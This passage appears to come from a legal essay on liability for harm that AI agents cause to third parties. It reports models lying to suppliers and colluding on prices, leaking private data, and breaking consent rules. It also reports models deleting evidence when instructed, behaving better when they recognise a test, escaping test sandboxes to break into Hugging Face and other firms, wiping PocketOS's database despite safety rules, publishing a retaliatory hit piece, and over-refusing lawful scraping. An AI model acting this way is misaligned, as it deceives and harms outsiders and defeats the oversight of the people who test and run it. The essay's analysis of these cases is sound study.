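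Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) ran each of the three models six times alone and then in four shared games. All three lied to suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier for a price of $1.00. The supplier refused, so Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged.

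If the new supplier had been a real business, it would have had a good initial basis for a fraud claim. Asking for $1.00 is ordinary bargaining, but Opus 5.5 made a specific false statement about another company's price, and the supplier acted on it. This is close to *Kabatchnick*, in which the landlord allegedly invented a rival offer.

Models also get prices wrong by mistake, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from when it wrote the statement, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up. A court that imputed to Dana only what her AI agent had received or opened during the task could use much the same test. The test can still count a mistake as a lie, because a model can overlook a figure in a long record, as a person can.

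GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds, and its notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The model also wrote that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

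Newer models do not consistently treat third parties better or worse than older ones. Opus 5 suggested or took part in price-fixing in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times but decided against it each time. OpenAI's models have moved in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra never lied, but GPT-6 Sol is the first GPT model Andon Labs has seen lie to suppliers.

GPT-6 Astra also made the most money, averaging $15,515 against $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Opus 5.5. A firm whose agent had lied to suppliers therefore could not easily argue that a competent negotiator has to lie. It could argue that honesty was expensive, because a simulated year costs $810 in usage fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. The strength of that excuse would depend on how much harm the cheaper model was likely to cause. Six runs per model are enough to show that a model sometimes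 lies, but they give only a rough idea of how often.

### Information that suits one recipient but not another

A test of confidentiality has to account for who receives the information as well as how sensitive it is. Dana's AI agent should tell Dana, but not Omar, about Lee's offer. Computer scientists call this contextual integrity, the idea that information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it.

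*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 936 office tasks in 11 simulated applications, including email, calendars and shared documents. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to send a hiring manager an update on a job candidate. The agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, finds the candidate's background check among the files and includes sensitive details from it, though nobody asked for them and the update didn't need them.

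The researchers used language models to write the tasks and to decide what the agents should keep private. An item counted as private only if a model playing three characters, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one relaxed, judged sharing it inappropriate in every role. A further check compared the result with privacy laws or policies. The instructions never requested the private items, but they often encouraged agents to include too much, for example by asking for a briefing that the reader could understand without other documents.

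Each model ran in an agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools. The table gives some of the results from Guo and colleagues.

| Model and framework | Tasks with a leak in a single run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
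| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates don't estimate how often agents leak in ordinary office work, because the researchers kept only tasks on which another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked something. They also did not give the agents the privacy rules, and a firm that explained its rules might see fewer leaks. The comparisons between agents are more informative. Every agent completed at least 93% of the tasks, so high leakage was not necessary to get the work done. Claude Opus 5 also leaked more in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, which suggests that responsibility for a leak may not lie only with the company that trained the model.

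The agents were much better at protecting information that looks secret. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details they were supposed to protect, but 84.7% of the personal preferences and 76.5% of the booking details. Lee's $16,400 offer is more like a booking detail than a card number, because nothing about the figure shows that it is confidential. An agent would have to remember Lee's request and recognize that it applied to the message to Omar.

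Most of these leaks look like errors, since the agent gained nothing from them and nobody told it to disclose the information. Error would be a good answer to a fraud claim but not to a claim for breach of confidence, which does not require dishonesty. The possibility of error also makes supervision more important. If a firm has the same agent do similar work every week, the five-run figures are a better guide to the risk of leaks than the single-run ones.

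The recipient's position also affects how much agents disclose. *CI-Work* (2026), which simulated company workplaces, found that agents leaked more when writing to superiors than to subordinates, and generally less when writing to people outside the company. Some of the disclosures to superiors that the test counted as leaks may be less objectionable in law, because human agents normally have to pass material facts on to their principal. Group conversations are harder because a message has to be appropriate for everyone who reads it. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites a separate test in which assistants leaked substantially more in groups.

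*BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that arrange medical care on patients' behalf. The agents opened the guidance on when to get consent in 76% of runs, but often broke it even after reading it. Some submitted a request to release medical records before confirming what the patient had agreed to share, and with whom. The patient is closer to a principal than to a third party, but an agent that fails to get its own patient's consent may well fail to get an outsider's.

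These agents do not seem to have broken rules to save work. Among runs that achieved everything the task required, those that broke a rule averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for those that followed the rules. In seven of the hardest scenarios, agents achieved the required results in 52 runs, but no run passed the strict test that also covered the rules. Each of these seven scenarios included a permission that almost every agent missed.

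This closely resembles the garage example, in which Dana's AI agent opened the report on the brakes and then unlocked the van. A human who read the consent rule and released the records anyway would probably have been negligent. A firm would also have trouble defending its supervision if it could prove only that it had given the agent the rule.

An agent that breaks a rule may have missed it or may have put the task first. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) helps separate these explanations. It gives an agent a job that it cannot finish without breaking a workplace rule, such as one requiring a customer's consent, while the user is unavailable to answer questions. In one version the rule is in an internal document, in another the user states it in the instructions, and in a third there is no rule. An agent that breaks the rule only when it is in the document probably overlooked it, but this explanation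 is less convincing if the agent also breaks the rule when the user has stated it.

### Breaking the law to finish the task

The same distinction matters when a task is illegal. *ScrapeBench* (2026) had agents scrape websites, which means automatically copying their contents. Some sites prohibited this in their terms of service, so their owners were in roughly the same position as Amazon in its dispute with Perplexity. Under one ordinary set of instructions, Claude complied with the prohibition 40.1% of the time and Gemini 26.8%. When the researchers supplied legal materials with the task, the rates rose to 83.6% and 75.2%.

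On the 269 test websites whose terms did not restrict scraping, Claude's rate of wrongly refusing to scrape fell from 16.4% to 8.2%, and Gemini's fell from 12.6% to 1.5%, so the agents did not improve just by refusing more often. Much of the earlier misconduct seems to have come from not knowing or not considering the rules. This is encouraging for third parties, but a deployer that could have supplied the legal materials and didn't may find its agent's misconduct harder to excuse.

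Legal materials are less likely to solve the problem when the user wants the agent to break the rules. Under an adversarial prompt, GPT, Kimi, Qwen and Grok complied with the prohibitions less than 12% of the time. Other agents refused broadly, so neither group distinguished well between permitted and prohibited scraping. Breaching a website's terms is also a fairly minor violation, since it may be a breach of contract without being a crime. An agent that ignores such terms might still refuse to help with something worse.

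*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether agents would delete evidence of fraud and of a violent crime against an employee when instructed to. The researchers collected ten responses from each model and read its reasoning. GLM 4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, explicitly chose to delete the evidence in nine responses, and the researchers classified the tenth as implicitly illegal. Following orders would not be a defence for a human assistant who deleted such evidence. Ten responses to one scenario cannot establish a general rate, and Z.AI has since released newer models.

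The researchers classed agents that refused but did nothing more as neutral, and put those that also tried to help in a separate category. Some agents tried to warn the police through a messaging tool, although the test gave them no direct way to contact the police. Agency law permits human agents to report a principal's crime but seldom requires them to, so a neutral agent may have done everything the law would require of a person.

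Counting refusals can also be misleading, because, as *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found in legal-practice tasks, agents sometimes take harmful steps before they refuse.

### When the model recognises the test

Simulations are safe and cheap to repeat, but a model may detect that the people in them are not real, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in Vending-Bench 2. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model recalled details from the paper describing the test. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It was partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers and sudden refund requests. It also placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished twelfth.

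A model's conduct in a test is hard to interpret if the model suspects it is being tested. A model that refuses a refund to a customer it believes is fictional might pay a real one. A model might also behave better than usual because it thinks somebody is watching.

There is some evidence of the second effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, covered one change to one task and did not involve third parties, so it is only suggestive.

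In its own audits, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how this changes the model's behaviour, or even whether it makes it better or worse. The complaint seems fair, because a deployer cannot tell from the percentage alone how far to trust a good result.

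A developer that relies on clean test results to prove it took reasonable care may have to show that the model did not recognise the tests. A claimant has an easier task if the model lied in a test. The lie may not show how often the model deceives real people, but it makes it harder for the developer to argue that it had no reason to check.

Testing agents with real customers would remove part of this problem. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. The early results involve too few customers to show much about how the agents treat them. One business, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales.

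## Incidents in which AI agents harmed outsiders

In 2026, AI agents also caused losses outside simulations. Developers' models entered other organisations' computer systems during tests, a coding agent deleted a software company's main database, and another agent published a personal attack on a man who had rejected its code. No court appears to have decided who should pay for these losses.

### Models that left their tests

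In July, OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which a model has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards in its public products. The test gave them no direct internet access, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they got online, looked for the answers elsewhere and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

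The models obtained limited private data and login details for internal services, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

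OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model entered real organisations' systems, and the company later found a fourth. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. The prompts also set no limit on where the models could look for the answer.

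Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records, according to Anthropic's follow-up in September. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had not noticed anything. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported.

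OpenAI built its models, chose their task and ran the test, so a court would not have to divide responsibility between a developer, a deployer and a user. Hugging Face would still need a legal ground for a claim. Vicarious liability is a difficult one because it requires the agent to have committed a tort, and an AI agent may not be able to commit one. A court could get around this by asking whether a human tester who did the same thing would have committed a tort. But Hugging Face may not need that argument, because it has strong evidence that OpenAI itself was careless.

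Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own report. In late May, an internal team saw an agent getting internet access it was not allowed to have. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. Testing maximum ability is no reason to monitor models less, though OpenAI can reasonably say that such a test needs models that do not refuse to attack.

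This is a failure of supervision in the ordinary sense. Section 7.05 of the Restatement does not literally apply, because it concerns legal agents, but a court can ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care with a dangerous tool. It can ask the same about Anthropic, which acknowledged that checking the internet connections beforehand or monitoring the tests live could have revealed the problem sooner. Blaming Irregular would not help Anthropic much, because Anthropic's models made the open connection dangerous.

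Developers are not the only ones who test their models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. A victim suing for negligence over those actions would start with the Institute's precautions.

Hugging Face's losses seem to be mostly financial, which weakens a negligence claim. It could argue that the intrusion damaged its property, since it had to rebuild machines. Computer-crime statutes deal with financial loss more directly, but they require intent or knowledge, and the federal one excludes claims for negligently designed software. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company could be liable under the federal statute when an autonomous agent did the hacking. In Amazon's case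 against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated the AI agent as a tool of the customer who used it. OpenAI was the user here, so on that reasoning the access would count as OpenAI's.

It is harder to show that OpenAI intended the access. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then carried on. If a court imputed the agent's knowledge to OpenAI, the company would be treated as having known what was happening, even though its staff did not. But such text is unreliable evidence of what a model believes. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had believed their targets were simulated, because they had mostly written this in their reasoning. By September it had concluded that the reasoning was biased. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous.

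### Lawsuits and regulators

Hugging Face's chief executive has demanded $100 million from OpenAI, though the demand is not a lawsuit, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. In September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime statute. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit also relies on AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from blaming harm on an AI's autonomy. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

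The nonprofit must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports an allegation that it did. The nonprofit may also have trouble because AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and nobody hacked the nonprofit.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November for public nuisance and unfair competition. Neither claim requires the state to show that it was a victim of the intrusion. The state is seeking a court order, OpenAI's profits from the conduct and $2,500 per violation, none of which would compensate Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times. Some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. OpenAI replied that the suit singles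 it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI learned of the attack. The state says OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI said in its August report that its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and that it connected the alert to the intrusion the next day and then notified Hugging Face. Both accounts have OpenAI finding out after Hugging Face, which had announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible.

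Fifteen other state attorneys general had already told OpenAI to preserve evidence (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). In Europe, the Commission's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Formal investigations could begin in December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). But lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such testing (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). A bill in Congress that cites the Hugging Face breach has a similar gap, because its reporting duty excludes structured testing (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*).

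| Injured person | Possible defendants | Duty | Evidence needed | Claim or settlement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Reasonable care in running tests; no knowing unauthorised access | Test logs, earlier warnings, staff knowledge, clean-up costs | $100 million demand; suits by a nonprofit and California; no settlement reported |
| Organisations that Claude models entered | Anthropic, Irregular | Reasonable care in isolating tests | Prompts, connection checks, the two firms' agreement, data taken or deleted | None reported |
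| People whose employee records OpenAI's agents reached | OpenAI | Reasonable care | Which records the agents opened, and any resulting loss | Part of California's allegations; no individual claim reported |

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In late April, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 hit a login problem in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database, which also deleted the backups. This took about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the cloud provider's platform did not require anyone to confirm the deletion.

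PocketOS was the user, so its own loss is a matter between it and its suppliers. The agent can't pay compensation, so PocketOS would have to seek it from Cursor, Anthropic or the cloud provider. Its rights against the firms it dealt with depend mainly on its contracts with them, and such contracts often limit what a customer can recover. The suppliers could also argue that PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could access it.

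The rental businesses are third parties. They did not choose the agent, write its rules or give it access, and they may not have known that PocketOS used one. Suppose one of them loses its bookings for a holiday weekend and, as a result, $4,000. Its best claim is against PocketOS for failing to provide the promised service. The business would normally not have to prove that PocketOS was careless, and PocketOS could not avoid liability by blaming its software, just as it could not by blaming its staff. But the contract might cap the claim at, say, a month's fees.

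The rental business could avoid the cap by suing Cursor or Anthropic for negligence. But courts are usually reluctant to compensate financial losses in negligence cases. That obstacle would not apply if the court treated the deleted records as damaged property, though American courts disagree on whether to do so. A traveller who arrived to find no car would have to claim from the rental business.

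If PocketOS pays the $4,000, it can try to recover the money from its suppliers. Its carelessness with the token might reduce how much it recovers, but doesn't reduce what it owes the rental business.

| Injured person | Possible defendants | Duty | Evidence needed | Claim or settlement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (user) | Cursor, Anthropic, the cloud provider | Contract terms; reasonable care in design | Contracts, safety rules, agent's log, who created and stored the token | Brinsa reports none |
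| Rental businesses (customers) | PocketOS first; possibly its suppliers | PocketOS's promise of a service; suppliers' duty of care is doubtful | Service contract, lost bookings, cost of restoring records | Brinsa reports none |

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a minor performance improvement, which Shambaugh rejected. Willison (2026), in a note titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* after Shambaugh's own post, describes the submission as clearly AI-generated. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, then went through Shambaugh's past contributions and published a post accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness (The Decoder, *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*). In a summary reprinted in Schneier's *Malicious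 AI* (2026), Shambaugh says the agent was trying to damage his reputation and "shame me into accepting its changes".

Defamation requires a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. Calling a person selfish is mostly opinion, so Shambaugh might have no claim over that accusation, whoever wrote it. He would have a much better case if the post had falsely said that he took money to reject the code, though he would still have to show that the defendant was at least negligent.

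The obvious defendant is whoever ran the agent. If a human had written the post for somebody else, Shambaugh could have sued the writer and used the lawsuit to find out who was behind it. In a later post that Longterm Wiki reproduces, he reports that the operator had come forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator had left the agent running for six days after the attack and had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did.

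Shambaugh could sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order GitHub (the site where the agent submitted its code) or the model providers to hand over account records. American courts protect anonymous speech, so many would first require evidence that his claim had merit. He would also have to act quickly, because many states allow only a year to sue for defamation.

Even if the operator were found, their responsibility would depend on what they had told the agent to do. A reader of Schneier's blog observed that nobody can tell whether the agent was autonomous without seeing its prompt. If the operator told it to retaliate, they would be responsible for the post, just as Dana would be for a lie she ordered. If the operator didn't, a court would have to consider whether the operator was careless to let the agent publish unchecked.

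The six days could also matter because, under section 577 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, people can be liable if they know that defamatory material is on property they control and unreasonably leave it there. The rule suits graffiti on a wall better than an online account, but the reasoning is similar. Shambaugh would have to prove that the operator knew about the post and could have removed it.

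Claims against other defendants are less likely to succeed. Federal law generally protects GitHub from liability for what its users publish. To win against a model provider, a plaintiff would have to prove which model wrote the false statement and what the provider did wrong.

Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that a later article about the dispute, on the news site Ars Technica, quoted words he had never written. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated them. The defendant is easy to identify in this case, since a publisher is responsible for its articles whatever tool produced the text, but the invented quotations may not have harmed his reputation.

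| Injured person | Possible defendants | Duty | Evidence needed | Claim or settlement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Shambaugh | The anonymous operator; less plausibly, model providers or GitHub | Not to publish defamatory falsehoods, at least negligently | Operator's identity, prompts, logs, falsity of specific statements, harm to reputation | None reported |

### How much the reports can prove

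Most of these accounts come from people with a stake in them. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the fullest reports on their own intrusions, although both gave outside investigators access. California's figures are allegations in a lawsuit. Shambaugh is the victim in his case, and the operator gave their version anonymously.

The reports also don't show how often agents cause harm. Anthropic's first review found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but it missed an incident and covered only tests, not customers' ordinary use. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Those figures come from one situation that researchers designed to provoke the behaviour.

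News coverage also favors conspicuous incidents, such as a database disappearing in nine seconds. Other harms can go unreported because the victim may never find out, as when an AI agent misleads someone buying a van.

### Were the agents "rogue"?

Headlines about OpenAI and PocketOS called the agents "rogue", which suggests an employee who has abandoned the job. Such an employee's conduct falls outside section 7.07, but this exception depends on the employee's purpose, not on whether the conduct was surprising or forbidden.

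By that test, the PocketOS agent stayed within its task, because it was trying to fix a login problem when it broke its rules. Anthropic says its models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given".

OpenAI has a better argument that its agents departed from their assigned task. Some stopped working on their own tests and obtained access and information for other agents, and one wrote that it had "diverged" from its original task. Stealing the answers also defeats the purpose of a test, although an employer is still liable when a salesperson defeats its purpose by lying to meet a quota. OpenAI (2026) weakened the argument by first describing the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark.

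Shambaugh's case is the closest. Shaming a reviewer into accepting code is a bad way of doing the assigned work, whereas revenge for a rejection resembles the restaurant manager's attack in the car park. It is unclear how a court would distinguish the two in software. The exception exists partly because employees have private lives for which an employer should not be liable. An AI agent has no private life, so there is less reason to apply the exception to it, unless perhaps an outsider has taken control of it.

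Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, objects to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and says audit trails have shown that supposedly uncontrollable systems were doing what people told them to do. His account does not fit PocketOS, whose agent broke written rules. Such conduct is more accurately described as a risk that comes with the task.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes this argument about OpenAI, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's data partly support it. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Complex cheating had also become more common during an earlier training run. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model broke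 into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. A firm that gives a capable agent an impossible task and no way to stop should expect it to try things nobody intended.

Foreseeability helps a victim prove negligence, but a firm that took every reasonable precaution could still cause harm. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Without an equivalent of section 7.07 for software, Hugging Face would have to bear the loss itself if OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

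## What AI agents should be built to do for third parties

When nobody has to pay for the harm an AI agent causes, third parties depend on how its developer built it to behave. Some developers publish specifications of how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Both address what someone working for one person owes to everybody else, a question agency law has long had to answer.

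These documents describe aims that the models don't always meet. Anthropic acknowledges this in the constitution's introduction, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses "principal" more broadly than agency law does. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Claude should give weight to their instructions, while for other people it should consider their interests but need not do what they ask. In a negotiation, for instance, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests, which is roughly a broker's position.

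Omar's status under this scheme depends on how Dana sets up the sale. If Claude works as her assistant and answers her email, Omar is an outsider. If she puts a Claude-based sales bot on her website and Omar types into it, he is a user, and therefore a principal, with protections that Dana cannot remove. For example, Claude may not deceive him in ways that could cause him real harm, and it must give him basic safety information if a life is at risk. Agency law treats Omar as a third party in both cases, because he never asked the software to act for him.

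Even as a user, Omar might not hear about the collision. In one passage, Anthropic lets Claude withhold information that an operator doesn't want to share for business reasons. In another, it tells Claude not to withhold information from users on an operator's behalf in ways that damage their interests. Omar is about to overpay by $2,500, so the second passage seems to fit him better, but a designer could reasonably read the two together as either allowing Claude to stay silent or requiring it to tell him.

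Anthropic is much clearer about lies. Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", and this rules out even white lies, such as telling someone you love a gift that you dislike. The law is more lenient, since white lies seldom amount to fraud. But Anthropic's rule covers only what Claude itself asserts. If Dana asks Claude to draft a false message that she will send under her own name, Claude has to weigh the likely harm before deciding whether to help. It should still refuse to help her cheat Omar.

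The factors Anthropic lists for weighing harm include its probability and severity, how many people it affects and whether they consented. Negligence law uses a similar calculation. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss. Suppose new brakes would cost Dana $400, and a test drive without them has a 2% chance of causing $60,000 in injuries. The expected loss is $1,200, so Dana should pay for the brakes. Unlike a court, Claude should also count harm to Anthropic's reputation, although Anthropic says that it doesn't want Claude to favour the company's interests more generally.

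OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it reorganised the document around five values. According to Newsroom America's summary of these values, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

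The order of priority among the rules probably matters more to outsiders than these values do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the top-level rules, which neither developers nor users can override, now put more emphasis on not exposing private personal information or breaking applicable laws. Dana therefore couldn't authorise a fraud on Omar. By contrast, OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from the top level to a level that users can override, which is odd because side effects often fall on people other than the user. Mowshowitz regrets this change but notes that it may make little practical difference.

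Another new rule requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even in what looks like a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. This is a sensible response to incidents such as Claude models breaking into real companies' systems during tests. OpenAI's models also may not delegate a forbidden act to another system.

OpenAI's position on lying to outsiders is less clear. In the edition OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier, the rule against lying was a default against misleading the user, which instructions could override. The ban on illegal acts would still have protected Omar from fraud, but perhaps not from a bluff about Dana's lowest price. The same edition warned models about spreading inaccurate and damaging information about a person, which is close to what Scott Shambaugh complained of.

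Anthropic and OpenAI are both wary of models that report wrongdoing. Anthropic accepts that it could in principle be right for Claude to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission, once it has tried everything else. For now, it wants Claude to rule this out almost entirely, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could do serious harm and society has no established way to handle such reports. OpenAI's 2025 edition told models not to make themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

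The table compares these aims with the duties of a human agent. "More" means the developer wants more from its model than the law requires of a person.

| Issue | Human agent's legal position | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies that cause a loss | Liable for fraud | Same | Same, through the ban on illegal acts |
| White lies, and bluffs about the lowest price | Usually not liable | More: Claude should not tell them | About the same: the 2025 rule on lying protected users and they could override it |
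| Honest mistake about authority | Liable even if careful | Less: the honesty rules concern what Claude believes | Less: honesty concerns what the model knows |
| Physical danger the agent creates | Must take reasonable care | About the same | About the same |
| An outsider's secret | Must keep it if received in confidence | Less definite: privacy is one value among many | More for private personal details, less definite for business secrets |
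| Unlawful instructions | Need not obey, and liable for any resulting tort | Same: Claude should refuse | Same, and users cannot override it |
| Reporting a principal's wrongdoing | Often may, seldom must | Less than the law permits | Less than the law permits (2025 edition) |

The gap on authority is the easiest to miss because an AI agent that sincerely but mistakenly claims to have permission still meets both companies' standards of honesty.

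### Loyalty within the law

O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and have the law require developers to build AI agents that refuse to act illegally for their principals, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They call these agents "Law-Following AIs" and contrast them with "AI henchmen", loyal agents that will carry out an unlawful order, or choose an unlawful method themselves if that is the best way to get what the principal wants.

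Agency law has never given principals a right to an agent who will break the law for them, because agents have to follow only lawful instructions. But software may be more likely than people to cheat when asked, as GPT-4 was in the experiment by Köbis and colleagues. A duty to build AI agents that refuse such requests would restore some of the protection that third parties get from people's reluctance to cheat.

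O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments' use of AI agents because damages deter governments least. Legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so the prospect of paying damages may not stop them from using AI agents unlawfully. Governments have also needed many human employees to go along with illegal actions. In its constitution, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally required.

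O'Keefe and colleagues argue that programmers no longer need to translate laws into code, because AI models can read laws as they are written. An agent could look up the statutes and cases that apply, reason about them, keep track of changes and consult a lawyer when the answer is unclear. Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers coding a few rules, such as the traffic laws for a self-driving car, but nobody can reduce a rule like "take reasonable care" to a formula.

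The proposal would clearly help Omar if Dana ordered her AI agent to lie. It would help the pedestrian less, because Dana never gave an unlawful order about the brakes. An agent that refuses only crimes and deliberate wrongs could still ignore the garage's report and unlock the van. To protect the pedestrian, the agent must also take reasonable care. Such an agent is much harder to build because it must be able to recognise the danger.

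### Access controls, disclosure and a chance to intervene

Desai and Riedl rely more on ordinary engineering. They want interfaces that restrict what an AI agent can do, training that adds agency law's duties of loyalty, and explanations that let users prevent or correct an agent's actions. Most of this is for the user's benefit, so each part needs to be assessed separately for what it does for third parties.

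Access controls can prevent some unauthorised deals. For example, Dana's AI agent might be able to complete a sale only through a form that rejects any price below $15,500 and has no space for a warranty. But the agent could still promise Omar a year of free repairs in a message, and he might rely on that promise. To protect him, the system should also show him what the agent has power to agree to. An outsider cannot be expected to discover private restrictions, but software can easily display them.

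Loyalty training prevents the company behind the agent from steering Dana, the user, towards a worse deal. It does not directly help Omar, the third party, and a more loyal agent may bargain harder against him. Developers should therefore add this training only alongside matching duties of honesty towards third parties.

Disclosing who the principal is helps third parties the most. A seller can sue a human agent who hides the principal, but if the agent is software, a seller who doesn't know the principal's name may have nobody to sue.

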